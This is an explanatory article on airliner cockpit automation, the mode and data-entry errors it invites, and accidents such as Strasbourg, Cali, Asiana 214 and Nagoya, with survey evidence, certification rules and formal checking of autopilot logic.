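# Cockpit automation, the pilot errors it creates, and whether pilots can still take over in time

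## What cockpit automation does and what is left to the pilots

Cockpit automation is the equipment on a flight deck that does work pilots once did by hand or in their heads. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) defined automation similarly, as a device or system that performs all or part of a function a human operator used to perform. On an airliner, the main part is the autoflight system, which consists of the autopilot, flight director, automatic throttle and flight management system (FMS). Airlines bought this equipment because it holds a course precisely for hours and saves fuel. It also let them do without the navigator and the flight engineer, as Olson noted in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2001), a research review written at the US Air Force's staff college.

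The two remaining pilots manage the flight and are expected to take over when something goes wrong. In a take-over, a human takes control of the flight path, or of the spacing between aircraft, from the automation.

### One flight

Before departure the pilots type the flight into the FMS, the computer that holds the programmed route and steers the autopilot along it. They use a keyboard and small screen between the two seats to enter the runway, the waypoints, the cruising altitude and the aircraft's weight. The mode control panel, just below the windscreen, is a row of knobs, buttons and number windows for setting a speed, a heading, an altitude or a rate of descent. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF ALAR Briefing Note 1.2* (2000), part of its guidance on preventing approach and landing accidents, the panel is for the current phase of flight and the keyboard is for both that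 phase and later ones.

The autoflight system shows its status in a third place, the mode display, a line of short codes that usually runs across the top of each pilot's main instrument screen. A mode is a setting that determines what the system will hold or reach, such as a vertical speed or a descent angle. The display shows which modes are active and which are armed, meaning they will start when a certain condition is met.

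A pilot flies the take-off by hand, while the automatic throttle sets the engines to take-off thrust. The flight director, usually a pair of bars over the artificial horizon, shows how far to raise the nose and which way to bank, and the pilot moves the controls to keep the bars centred. Once the pilot engages the autopilot, often within the first few minutes, it moves the control surfaces itself.

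During a climb, the automatic throttle usually holds a fixed thrust while the autopilot holds the airspeed by raising or lowering the nose. When the aircraft levels off, the autopilot holds the altitude and the automatic throttle holds the airspeed. Pilots therefore have to know which modes are active to know what is keeping the aircraft from flying too slowly. A pilot who acts on a wrong belief about the active modes makes a mode error, one of the characteristic mistakes of the automated cockpit.

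For most of the cruise, the FMS steers the aircraft. If a controller asks for a different heading, the pilot dials it in on the panel, and the aircraft leaves the programmed track to follow it. The pilots can also combine the two kinds of guidance, for instance by letting the FMS steer left and right while they set the descent themselves. Later, the FMS calculates where to begin the descent so that the engines can run near idle for much of the way down.

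Near the airport, the autopilot can follow two radio beams, one aligned with the runway and one with the descent path. On most flights, a pilot then disconnects the autopilot and lands by hand. In thick fog, the crew may use autoland, in which the autopilot flies the plane through touchdown. A US airworthiness rule, *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, requires quick-disconnect controls within each pilot's reach. The controls for the autopilot must be on the control wheels, and those for the automatic throttle must be on the thrust levers.

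### From flying to supervising

Engineers call the pilots' role supervisory control, in which a person gives an automatic system its goals, watches it work towards them and steps in if necessary. The engineer Thomas Sheridan identified five roles for the person in such systems, and Olson applied them to the cockpit. If a controller clears a flight to descend to 4,000 feet, for example, the pilots plan by choosing a mode that suits the clearance. They "teach" the system, in Sheridan's term, by entering 4,000 and selecting the mode. They then monitor the descent, intervene if the aircraft does something else, and learn from the result. Pilots can make mistakes at any of these steps. Olson interpreted the research as showing that, under supervisory control, wrong control actions had become rarer but failures to act when needed had become more common.

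How much pilots hand over to automation varies by task. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA paper, Wiener and Curry (1980) described control of a flight as nested loops. In the innermost loop, a device damps a rolling and yawing oscillation without instruction from the crew, because the oscillation is usually too quick for a human to control. The next loops out are moment-to-moment steering and then navigation, which either the pilots or the automation can do. The outermost loop contains occasional large decisions, such as which airport to divert to, and Wiener and Curry expected pilots to keep making them.

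The National Research Council offered a finer scale of ten levels, designed with air traffic control in mind. At level 1 the human gets no help, and at level 10 the computer acts alone and ignores the human. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, at level 6 it gives the human limited time to veto an action, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the human. A flight director would be at about level 4, and an autopilot that turns at a programmed waypoint is nearer level 7. The council advised keeping automation at the lower levels when a decision's consequences are uncertain or risky.

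The two pilots also divide the work between themselves. The pilot flying controls the flight path, while the pilot monitoring checks it and usually handles the radio and reads the checklists. The captain and first officer can each take either role. *Flightpath Management* (2022), non-binding guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, says the pilot flying is controlling the airplane whether the autoflight system is on or off. It says each pilot should know the current and intended flight path and be fully capable of flying it by hand, and the pilot monitoring should be ready to intervene.

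Supervising the automation can keep pilots busy. SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, points out that typing data into the system adds tasks, and that a late runway change can produce intense workload just when an entry error matters most. In such moments, the Flight Safety Foundation advises pilots to drop to a simpler level of automation by first dialing in a heading or flying by hand, and to reprogram the FMS later.

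### Keeping aircraft apart

Separation is the minimum distance or time that aircraft must keep between them, and several layers protect it. The first limits traffic before take-off. The busiest airports ration their landing and take-off slots months ahead. On the day of the flight, flow managers compare the expected traffic with what each airport and block of airspace can handle, and if there is too much, they hold some flights on the ground.

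Controllers are the next layer. They watch aircraft on radar or similar surveillance displays and issue headings, speeds and altitudes, typically keeping aircraft five nautical miles apart en route and three near an airport, or 1,000 feet apart vertically. In clear weather pilots can also watch for other aircraft, and a controller may let a crew that can see another aircraft take responsibility for staying clear of it. The last layer is TCAS, the on-board traffic alert and collision avoidance system, which works independently of air traffic control. When it calculates that another aircraft is dangerously few seconds away, it issues a resolution advisory (RA), a command to climb, descend or change vertical speed.

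Some of the layers do not cover every situation. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists the January 2025 collision between a regional jet approaching Washington and a US Army helicopter, which killed 67 people. The helicopter's crew had taken responsibility for avoiding the jet by eye, and TCAS gives no RAs that close to the ground. The manoeuvres also carry some risk. Boeing lists two flights in 2025 on which responding to an RA during cruise left someone seriously injured.

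Crews can break off an approach in two ways. In a go-around, they abandon the landing and climb away. The crew may choose this because the approach is unstable or they cannot see the runway, or a controller may order it. They add thrust, raise the nose and normally follow a published path that they have already loaded into the FMS. In a breakout, a controller orders them to turn and climb or descend away from the approach because another aircraft has strayed towards it. Breakouts matter most where aircraft approach parallel runways side by side. The crew cannot know the direction of a breakout in advance because it depends on where the other aircraft is.

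### The accident record

Flying has become much safer as automation has spread. The airline association IATA (2026) counted one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025. Boeing, which counts only larger jets, found that the fatal accident rate fell by 60% from 2006–2015 to 2016–2025, while departures rose by 22%.

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations according to their cockpit technology. The rates below are ten-year averages. The rates for the two oldest generations end at the point where those jets were making few flights.

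| Generation | In service from | Main change in the cockpit | Fatal accidents per million flights | Decade ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | 2.45 | about 1981 |
| Second | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | about 2008 |
| Third | 1980 | FMS, electronic displays, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 2025 |
| Fourth | 1988 | Electronic flight controls with envelope protection | 0.04 | 2025 |

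Envelope protection is flight control software that stops or resists commands that would stall, overspeed or overstress the aircraft. Fatal accidents that began with a loss of control in flight fell 91% from the third generation of airliners to the fourth, and Airbus credits envelope protection with much of that fall. Accidents where crews flew a controllable aircraft into the ground fell 87% from the second generation to the third, which Airbus credits to electronic displays, the FMS and terrain warnings.

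These figures overstate what automation did by itself. Engines, training, regulation and air traffic control improved over the same decades, and Airbus acknowledges the improvements in training and regulation. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. The last two rows are the fairest comparison because they cover the same ten years, but the aircraft still differ in age and use. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted for 2025 involved third-generation jets, two of them freighters more than thirty years old. One of the freighters lost an engine from its wing on take-off, which no autopilot could have prevented.

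Both manufacturers also leave out the Air India Boeing 787 that crashed after take-off in June 2025, because investigators had not yet classified the cause. Its 241 deaths on board would raise Boeing's count for 2016–2025 by more than a fifth. Even so, the gap between the early and late generations is so wide that automation seems unlikely to have made flying more dangerous overall.

In Boeing's data, final approach and landing take up about 4% of a typical flight but account for 48% of fatal accidents. A Flight Safety Foundation task force studied 76 approach and landing accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997 and found that poor interaction between crew and automation was a causal factor in 20% of them. Each event had several causes, and a sample of accidents cannot show how many others the same equipment prevented.

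### Two early warnings

Researchers described the difficulty before the third generation of jets had much of a record. Wiener and Curry wrote in 1980 that microprocessors had made it feasible to automate many cockpit tasks, so designers ought to ask whether they should automate a function rather than whether they could. They accepted that automation had benefits and singled out the ground proximity warning, an alarm that had sharply reduced collisions with terrain. But they doubted that automation could eliminate human error.

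In one case, a twin-engined Nord 262 took off from Los Angeles in 1979 with a device that sensed a loss of engine power and automatically turned that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the wind. It was meant to keep the crew from shutting down the wrong engine in a hurry. A broken hose triggered the device on a healthy engine, the crew then shut down the other one, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific. In another case, a Pan American Boeing 707 was cruising at 36,000 feet when its autopilot disengaged without the crew noticing. The aircraft lost 30,000 feet in a spiral before they recovered. In a third case, during an approach on autopilot, a bend in the descent beam 500 feet above the ground pitched the nose down sharply. The pilot was fully aware of what was happening but reacted so late that he pulled up very low. On a normal approach, an airliner at 500 feet is about 40 seconds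 from touchdown.

Such cases led Wiener and Curry to propose research on whether people need a "warm-up" period when they switch from watching to controlling, and on how fast manual skills fade. They also suspected that a moderately reliable system might be more dangerous than a poor one, because operators would come to trust it without getting practice at handling failures. They relied on anecdotes and accident reports, with few measurements, and knew of no accident that investigators had blamed on lost flying skill. They suggested that cockpit automation might already have passed its best point. That has not proved right for safety overall, but their questions about taking over remain relevant.

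In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is largely monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. She wrote mainly about industrial plants but took some examples from aviation. People are poor at monitoring. Laboratory studies had found that even motivated observers could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Taking over requires practised skills and an up-to-date understanding of what the process is doing, but an operator who only watches loses the skills and may never develop the understanding. A failure is also likely to demand more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom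 need a human to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training.

She also distinguished failures by their speed. If a process can be left alone for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is wrong. For somewhat faster failures, thoroughly drilled responses can give the person more time. If a failure runs its course within a few seconds, only a reliable automatic response will work. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process. Her example of a very fast process was a nuclear reactor, which she expressly contrasted with an aircraft.

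The contrast is reasonable for an aircraft in cruise, since the Pan American crew had several miles of air beneath them. It is less secure a few hundred feet above a runway, or between two aircraft descending side by side, and airports and air traffic services want aircraft to land and fly closer together. Whether a human can still take over depends on the time required and the time available. The time required runs from the onset of a problem until a human response has changed the outcome, including the time the aircraft takes to respond. The time available runs from the same onset until nothing can prevent an accident. A landing or separation system can rely on human takeover only if the time required is reliably shorter than the time available for ordinary crews and controllers who were not expecting trouble.

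## How pilots misread and mis-set the automation

Pilots cannot take over from the autoflight system until they notice that it is doing something they do not want. If they have misread its mode or entered the wrong instruction, the aircraft can fly a dangerous path smoothly and without an alarm. The longer the crew takes to notice, the less time they have to take over.

Engineers describe a system with modes as a state machine, a set of states and the rules for moving between them. The state of an autoflight system includes the active mode, any armed modes and the target values, such as an altitude or a rate of descent. The table gives three of the rules for a Boeing 737-300, simplified from Sarter and Woods's account in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), a set of studies for NASA.

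| Active mode | Event | Next mode | What starts the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude hold | Pilot sets a new altitude and selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | Pilot input |
| Vertical speed | Aircraft reaches the selected altitude | Altitude hold | Reaching a target |
| Vertical speed | Climb is too steep to keep a safe airspeed | Level change | Protection |

In level change mode, as in an ordinary climb, the thrust is fixed and the nose controls the airspeed, so the rate of climb is whatever the thrust allows. Pilots who think vertical speed mode is still active expect a steady rate of climb and may see it change sharply without touching anything.

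Pilots rely on a mental model of the automation that is simpler than the real system. When they are wrong about which mode is active, an otherwise sensible action can become a mode error. An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they expected. The surprise may come long after the crew's understanding stopped matching the system's actual state. The mismatch can begin when a pilot selects the wrong mode, when the system changes mode by itself, or when a pilot enters the wrong data in the right mode.

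### A wrong mode near Strasbourg

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg in cloud flew into a ridge, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The pilots had set the descent on the mode control panel, where a button switched a single number window between vertical speed and descent angle. The window shortened vertical speeds to two digits, so "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, while "-3.3" meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

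At a ground speed of 150 knots, an aircraft covers about 15,190 feet in a minute, so on a 3.3-degree slope it descends at roughly 880 feet per minute, or about 15 feet per second. At the same ground speed, a descent of 3,300 feet per minute is a slope of about 12 degrees, and the aircraft loses 55 feet per second.

The descent began at 5,000 feet. According to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*, the aircraft hit the ridge at 2,620 feet, about three nautical miles further on. At 150 knots, that distance takes 72 seconds. On a 3.3-degree slope, the aircraft would have passed that point at about 3,950 feet, more than 1,200 feet above the top of the ridge. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, so the pilots had to find the mistake on their instruments in roughly a minute.

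The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) listed signs of trouble that the crew missed: a descent rate four times the reference value, an abnormal nose-down attitude and a rising speed. The commission's conclusions, reprinted by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, help to explain why. The controller's radar headings had not lined the aircraft up in time, so the crew had to correct their track, prepare the aircraft for landing and begin the descent all at once.

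Investigators never proved how 3,300 feet per minute came to be set. The cockpit voice recording indicated that the crew intended a 3.3-degree descent, and the matching digits make a mode error the most natural explanation, but *Airbus A320-111*, the FAA's summary of the accident, describes this only as a possibility. The Commission of Investigation also considered a fault in the control panel but judged it very improbable. In every scenario the commission kept, the accident was possible only because the crew did not notice the excessive descent.

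### Modes that change by themselves

At Strasbourg, a pilot probably pressed too few buttons. In other cases the pilots' last input was reasonable, but the system then moved to a mode they did not expect. Sarter and Woods used the crash of an Indian Airlines A320 at Bangalore in 1990 as an example. The aircraft was in a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle, the autopilot holds airspeed by lowering the nose, and the system does not apply altitude limits programmed for the route.

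A pilot could enter open descent in at least three ways. Two involved pulling a knob, but the third required only selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off at the previous one. Sarter and Woods inferred that the pilot in one crash had not realised the aircraft was within 200 feet of its earlier target, where turning the altitude knob had a different effect. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

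Wind alone can also change a mode. *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*, a survey conducted in 2021, describes how this happens in vertical navigation, the mode in which the FMS manages altitude and speed together. The FMS calculates a descent path from the forecast wind. If the tailwind is stronger than forecast, the aircraft has to gain speed to stay on the path. Once it can no longer stay within 150 feet of the path without accelerating further, the system stops following the path and holds a speed instead. The pilots may then miss an altitude limit even though they entered everything correctly.

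Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, crashed at San Francisco on 6 July 2013 after a pilot unintentionally switched off automatic speed control. According to the 2014 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the weather was clear, but the radio beam for the descent path was out of service and the aircraft was too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected flight level change, a mode that flies to the altitude set on the panel. The crew had already set 3,000 feet in case of a go-around. That was above the aircraft, so the system began to climb.

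The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In flight level change mode, this put the automatic throttle into hold, a mode in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots on the flight deck noticed the change on the mode display. The pilot flying believed the automatic throttle would keep the aircraft from flying too slowly, as it would have in most other modes.

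At 500 feet, the speed was close to the target of 137 knots. The aircraft appeared to be where it should be, but its engines were at idle and it was descending too fast. The speed kept falling. The crew recognised that they were low and slow at about 200 feet, but they did not start a go-around until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away. It struck the seawall about 30 knots below its target speed, and three passengers died. In 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951 had also lost speed near the ground with its throttles at idle, though a faulty altimeter set off that sequence.

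The NTSB blamed the crew's handling of the descent, the unintended loss of speed control, the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed and the late go-around. It also listed as contributing factors the complexity of the automatic throttle and autopilot, and the inadequate descriptions of them in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. A pilot who knew the hold mode well could have made the same selection safely by watching the airspeed. The mode error therefore led to an accident only because the crew also failed to monitor airspeed.

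### The wrong data near Cali

The mode display stays correct even when a pilot enters the wrong data. On 20 December 1995, the crew of American Airlines flight 965, a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, accepted a controller's offer to land straight ahead on a different runway. They had to replan the approach in a few minutes, at night in a mountain valley. According to the Colombian civil aviation authority's 1996 report, one of the pilots then tried to steer towards a radio beacon called Rozo, which the approach chart identified by the letter R.

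The pilot typed "R" into the FMS and selected the first beacon on the list, Romeo, which was near Bogotá and more than 100 miles away. The intended beacon, Rozo, was stored in the database under its full name, so typing its chart identifier did not bring it up. The autoflight system flew accurately towards Romeo, turning left out of the valley while the aircraft continued to descend.

The crew noticed the turn and steered back to the right, but by then mountains stood between them and Cali. When the ground proximity warning sounded, they added thrust and raised the nose, but the speed brakes, panels on the wings that increase drag, were still extended. The aircraft hit a mountain about a dozen seconds after the first warning, and 159 of the 163 people on board died.

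The Colombian investigators blamed the crew for not planning the approach properly, for continuing it despite many cues to stop, and for not going back to basic radio navigation when the FMS became confusing. They also cited the difference in naming between the charts and the database. The crew had made matters worse earlier by telling the FMS to fly directly to a point, which removed the intermediate waypoints from the display, including one the controller had asked them to report passing.

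A simple check would have caught the wrong beacon, because the map display shows a newly entered route before the pilot confirms it. But the crew were short of time, which is when pilots are most likely to skip a check. A wrong entry can also go unnoticed for much longer than it did at Cali. In one incident that Sarter and Woods collected, a crew had levelled off at 29,000 feet but left the planned cruising altitude in the FMS at 31,000. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and its airspeed fell from 280 to 190 knots. After the pilots started the descent themselves, the FMS commanded a descent rate of 6,000 feet per minute to regain its path.

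### What pilots knew about their own aircraft

The accidents don't show whether these crews were unusual or whether most pilots had similar gaps in their knowledge. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, tried to find out with a survey, observations of training and a simulator experiment.

Earl Wiener had found that about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the type said its automation still surprised them, and about 20% said there were modes and features they did not understand. Building on this work, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, asking for specific incidents, and 135 replied. The largest group of problems, with 63 reports, concerned vertical navigation. Pilots could not picture the path the flight management system had calculated, or did not know which targets it was following.

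Another 54 reports concerned data entry. The airline was using three versions of the FMS software, which required different formats for the same altitude restriction. A pilot who used the wrong format got an "invalid entry" message with no hint of what was wrong. Another 28 reports described mode changes that pilots had not commanded. Only 15% of pilots replied, so the survey cannot show how common these problems were, but it did identify situations to test.

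Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. The pilots quickly learned the steps for routine tasks, but even in the last sessions many could not explain how parts of the system worked together.

Twenty pilots each flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft type, averaging about 1,000 hours in that kind of cockpit, and six were finishing their training. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control. Sarter and Woods included situations known to cause problems and asked the pilots questions during quiet periods.

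Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up an approach. The unusual ones went much worse:

- Just before take-off, Sarter and Woods asked how the pilots would abandon it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle would push the thrust levers forward again unless the pilot disconnected it. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step, and one of the four who included it did not know why it mattered.
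- Seven pilots knew no way to leave the approach mode once it had locked on to both radio beams, as they would have to do if a controller ordered a sudden turn. Seven more suggested at least one method that would not have worked.
- When the descent beam failed during the approach, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display from which its indications had disappeared.

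Five of the six trainees also entered a new target at least once without activating a mode that would follow it. Only two of the experienced pilots did so, once each. Experience helped with such slips, but it did not remove gaps in pilots' knowledge of rare situations. Several said afterwards that they had never noticed these gaps because the situations had never come up.

The pilots in the experiment were volunteers from one airline, and they answered several of the questions aloud instead of handling the event. The instructor told them not to hurry, and nobody timed their responses. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how many seconds a pilot needs to take over, but it suggests that many pilots would start with the wrong action.

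In a third paper, on mode awareness, Sarter and Woods argued that the usual idea of mode error was too narrow. It came from devices such as word processors, which do nothing until someone presses a key, so the user has to act to make an error. An autoflight system can run for hours and change modes without further input. A pilot can therefore make an error by doing nothing, and has to predict the next mode as well as know the current one. Sarter and Woods traced failures of mode awareness to two causes that reinforce each other. Pilots had an incomplete understanding of the system, and its displays gave them too little feedback to correct it.

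### How often it happens

In *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), De Boer and Dekker analysed questionnaires from 200 Dutch airline pilots, who were asked to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" They estimated that pilots had about three of these automation surprises a year. At the median of 28 flights a month, that would be roughly one in every 110 flights. In 90% of cases, the aircraft did not end up in an undesired state, such as off its assigned altitude. One pilot reported damage to the aircraft.

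The Brazilian survey drew 145 replies, four-fifths of them from Boeing 737 pilots. Respondents reported an average of two mode confusions in their last year of flying, though a third reported none. Nearly nine in ten found the modes controlling vertical path and speed the most confusing. When asked which phase of flight was most prone to confusion, 36% chose the approach, 23% the go-around, 22% the descent and none the cruise. Confusion therefore seems to be most common in the phases where pilots have the least height to correct it.

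The two surveys agree well, but both recruited volunteers and relied on memory. In the Dutch survey, 89% of pilots said they had discovered the problem themselves, as did 81% in the Brazilian one. Alerting systems caught 7% of the Dutch cases and 1% of the Brazilian ones, and air traffic control caught none. The surveys miss any confusion that the pilot never noticed, which makes the high rates of self-discovery less reassuring.

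*Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) is the broadest study whose evidence does not depend only on pilots' memories. The working group brought together regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots' representatives and researchers, including Sarter and Woods, to advise the FAA. Its report updated a 1996 report that the FAA had commissioned after the Nagoya accident, in which a crew and an autopilot worked against each other. The group studied 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 confidential reports, mostly from pilots. It also used trained observers' records of crews at work on 9,155 ordinary flights.

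The working group stated that investigators had cited mode selection errors in 27% of the accidents, which would be seven of the 26, but an appendix to the same report lists only two. The report does not explain the discrepancy, so the 27% deserves caution. Even the higher figure would apply only to accidents the group had chosen for their relevance to managing the flight path, not to all airline accidents.

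The evidence on data entry is firmer. About 60% of the confidential reports included some error in using the flight management computer. In nearly 60% of the reports, the aircraft strayed sideways from its assigned route, typically because it had accurately followed the wrong one. Reports of these deviations peaked in late 2005 and early 2006, when Atlanta and Dallas/Fort Worth were introducing departure procedures that relied on the flight management system. Many of the errors followed a late change of runway or clearance. One airline told the group that only one flight in ten went as the crew had originally entered it.

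The group also reviewed some 2,200 accounts from the observed flights in which the observer had rated the crew's use of automation as either poor or outstanding. Mode handling contributed to more than 40% of the poor ratings in the climb and the descent. In the same accounts, crews who failed to cross-check their entries rarely suffered for it because the data were nearly always right, so they had little reason to keep checking.

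The evidence suggests that airline crews routinely make mode and entry errors and correct nearly all of them. The dangerous ones are the few that happen close to the ground or go unnoticed for a minute.

### Displays, procedures and training

After Strasbourg, the Commission of Investigation recommended that the A320's main flight display show the target vertical speed or descent angle, and that the control panel show each one unambiguously. Airbus later made an inexpensive change to the panel, showing vertical speeds in four digits so that 3,300 feet per minute no longer looked like 3.3 degrees. French authorities had already warned airlines about the two modes in February 1992.

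Better mode displays help only if pilots look at them. The Brazilian researchers cite earlier work that found pilots spent less than 5% of their looking time on the mode display. Many airlines therefore require pilots to read each mode change aloud. In the Brazilian survey, about 35% of pilots said the best protection was to watch the display and call out changes. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, however, found that correct callouts and cross-checks did not fully protect crews from mode confusion, and some airlines found the callouts distracting. Crews who avoided trouble tended to work out in advance what a mode would do. Several airlines also admitted teaching pilots to concentrate on mode names at the expense of the flight path.

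Training could be better too. The working group cited a 2011 Boeing survey in which 61% of pilots said they had repeatedly struggled with FMS tasks during their first six months on a new type, and only 25% felt they had been adequately prepared. Sarter and Woods recommended practice in unusual situations, because pilots could often recite a fact about the system and still fail to use it when it mattered. The working group agreed that training should improve but did not expect it to eliminate FMS errors, which it found among pilots of all ages and cultures. For the longer term, it recommended fewer and simpler modes.

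Sarter and Woods also considered having the system block mistaken inputs. A computer can reject an impossible entry, but flying to Romeo was possible, and so was descending at 3,300 feet per minute. To block those commands, the system would need information about what the pilot intended. Otherwise it would have to require confirmation of almost everything the pilot did, often at the busiest moments.

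### The rule on flight-crew error

Regulators have since made some of these ideas a condition of approving new designs. The European rule, CS 25.1302, dates from 2007, and the FAA adopted its own version, § 25.1302, in 2013. Both rules require manufacturers to present controls and information clearly and unambiguously, and to let the crew see the effects of their actions. Equipment behaviour that matters to the crew must be predictable, and the crew must be able to intervene. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help pilots manage the kinds of errors the manufacturer can reasonably expect in service.

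The last requirement obliges designers to plan for the mistakes that trained pilots will make. The A320's older two-digit window would be hard to defend under such a rule, as would an automatic throttle that stops protecting the airspeed in one mode without an obvious warning. Under § 25.1329, the rule on flight guidance systems, designers also cannot rely on the position of a switch alone to show which mode is active.

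The rule's effect is hard to measure. It applies mainly to new designs, and airliners stay in service for decades, so many of those flying today were approved under earlier rules. Words such as "predictable" and "practicable" also leave much to the judgement of the manufacturer and the regulator. Test pilots usually know the system far better than an airline pilot who encounters a rare mode for the first time, so a trial can miss design problems that would mislead only a less expert pilot.

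### Checking the logic before anyone flies it

Since the autoflight system is a state machine, a computer can search it for behavior that a pilot wouldn't expect. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, developed a method that uses two state machines, one for the autopilot's actual logic and one for what a pilot believes about it. A program called a model checker feeds the same events into both, trying every possible sequence, and stops when their states differ in an important way. The sequence that produced the difference is a possible automation surprise.

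Rushby tested the method on an event that NASA researchers had seen in a simulator of the MD-88, an older twin-engined jet. The crew were climbing to 5,000 feet and had armed the autopilot to level off there. Near that altitude, the autopilot switched from armed to capture mode, which begins the level-off. An instant later, the captain adjusted the vertical speed, which cancelled the capture. The switch to capture mode had already cleared the armed setting, so the autopilot would no longer level off at 5,000 feet. The aircraft passed that altitude at about 4,000 feet per minute and levelled off some 500 feet too high.

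A pilot with a simple mental model of the automation expects the aircraft to level off at the selected altitude, but one turn of a wheel during the altitude capture removed that protection. The model checker found this sequence automatically. A designer could then change the logic and rerun the search to see whether the problem was gone or a new one had appeared.

Asaf Degani, a NASA researcher, and Michael Heymann applied a related test, asking whether the display and the manual give a pilot enough information to predict what the machine will do next. If two internal states look identical to the pilot but respond differently to the same button, even a fully attentive pilot can be surprised. The designer has to show the difference, remove it or explain it in training.

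These methods work best on small, well-defined pieces of logic. Someone has to specify the pilot's mental model, and real pilots have different ones. A full flight management system has so many combinations of modes and data that analysts must simplify it before searching it. The search can show that a surprise is possible, but not how likely it is. At Strasbourg, the panel distinguished the two modes by a label and a decimal point. A check that assumed pilots read the display perfectly would have passed it, so formal analysis complements tests with ordinary pilots but cannot replace them.

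### Whether "mode confusion" explains anything

Some researchers suspect that terms like "mode confusion" merely rename the problem. Investigators find that an aircraft was in a mode the crew did not want, infer that the crew were confused, and then give the confusion as the cause. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that related terms, including complacency and loss of situation awareness, also swap one label for another and are almost impossible to prove wrong. Sarter and Woods had already conceded part of this when they called situation awareness "just a label" for several mental processes that researchers ought to study separately.

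How an error is labelled can also affect which remedy is chosen. De Boer and Dekker used the Dutch survey to compare an explanation based on excessive trust in automation with one based on pilots trying to make sense of a complex system. They favoured the second, partly because 59% of the pilots who described a surprise said it had not changed their trust in the automation. But 63% of those pilots had blamed a system malfunction, and the researchers counted those answers as a lack of understanding. Pilots may also judge their own overconfidence poorly, so the result is suggestive at best.

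The best reply to the sceptics is that a claim of mode error, unlike a claim of some vague loss of awareness, is precise enough to be proved wrong. An investigator has to name the mode the pilot believed was active, the actual mode, and the action that suited only one of them. A recording of the crew calling out the correct mode would count strongly against the claim. Researchers can also predict such errors before an accident. Sarter and Woods chose the abandoned take-off as a test because they expected pilots to misunderstand the automatic throttle, and most of them did. About three years before the Asiana crash, certification pilots also raised concerns about the 777's missing speed protection when they met the same behaviour in the newer Boeing 787.

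The evidence for this explanation is stronger for some accidents than for others. The Asiana pilot survived and told investigators what he had expected the automatic throttle to do. Both Strasbourg pilots died, so their understanding of the mode has to be inferred from two digits and a few words on a recording.

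## When pilot and computer command against each other

The crews at Strasbourg and San Francisco noticed their problem too late, but until then the aircraft would have responded to a correct command. In some other accidents, the pilots noticed that something was wrong and acted, but the automation kept countering their inputs. Extra time may not help in such a case. If the automation is slowly overcoming the pilot's inputs, the pilot's position gets worse the longer the conflict lasts.

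The worst of these accidents involved the tail, which has two surfaces for raising and lowering the nose. The pilot moves the elevator, a flap along the rear edge, with the control column. The horizontal stabiliser, the larger surface in front of it, pivots slowly to take over the steady load, so the pilot does not have to keep pushing or pulling the column. Pilots call this trimming. They trim with a switch on the control wheel or by turning a larger wheel beside their seats, and an autopilot trims automatically. On the Airbus A300-600R, the stabiliser and elevator together have about three times the area of the elevator alone, so a stabiliser at one extreme can overpower an elevator at the other.

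### Nagoya, 1994

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines A300-600R crashed while approaching Nagoya at night in good visibility, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The first officer was flying by hand. The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) reconstructed the last 100 seconds from the flight recorders.

| Seconds | Altitude (feet) | Event |
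|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,070 | First officer accidentally triggers go-around mode |
| 13 | 1,040 | Both autopilots engage in go-around mode, with the stabiliser 5.3 degrees nose-up |
| About 31 | 880 | Stabiliser reaches 12.3 degrees, close to its nose-up limit |
| 44 | 700 | First officer disconnects both autopilots |
| 52 | 570 | Automatic stall protection adds thrust |
| 58 | 500 | Captain takes control and pushes fully forward |
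| 66 | 600 | Captain adds thrust to go around, with the nose 21.5 degrees up |
| 86 | 1,730 | Aircraft, already stalled, begins to fall |
| 100 | Ground | Impact |

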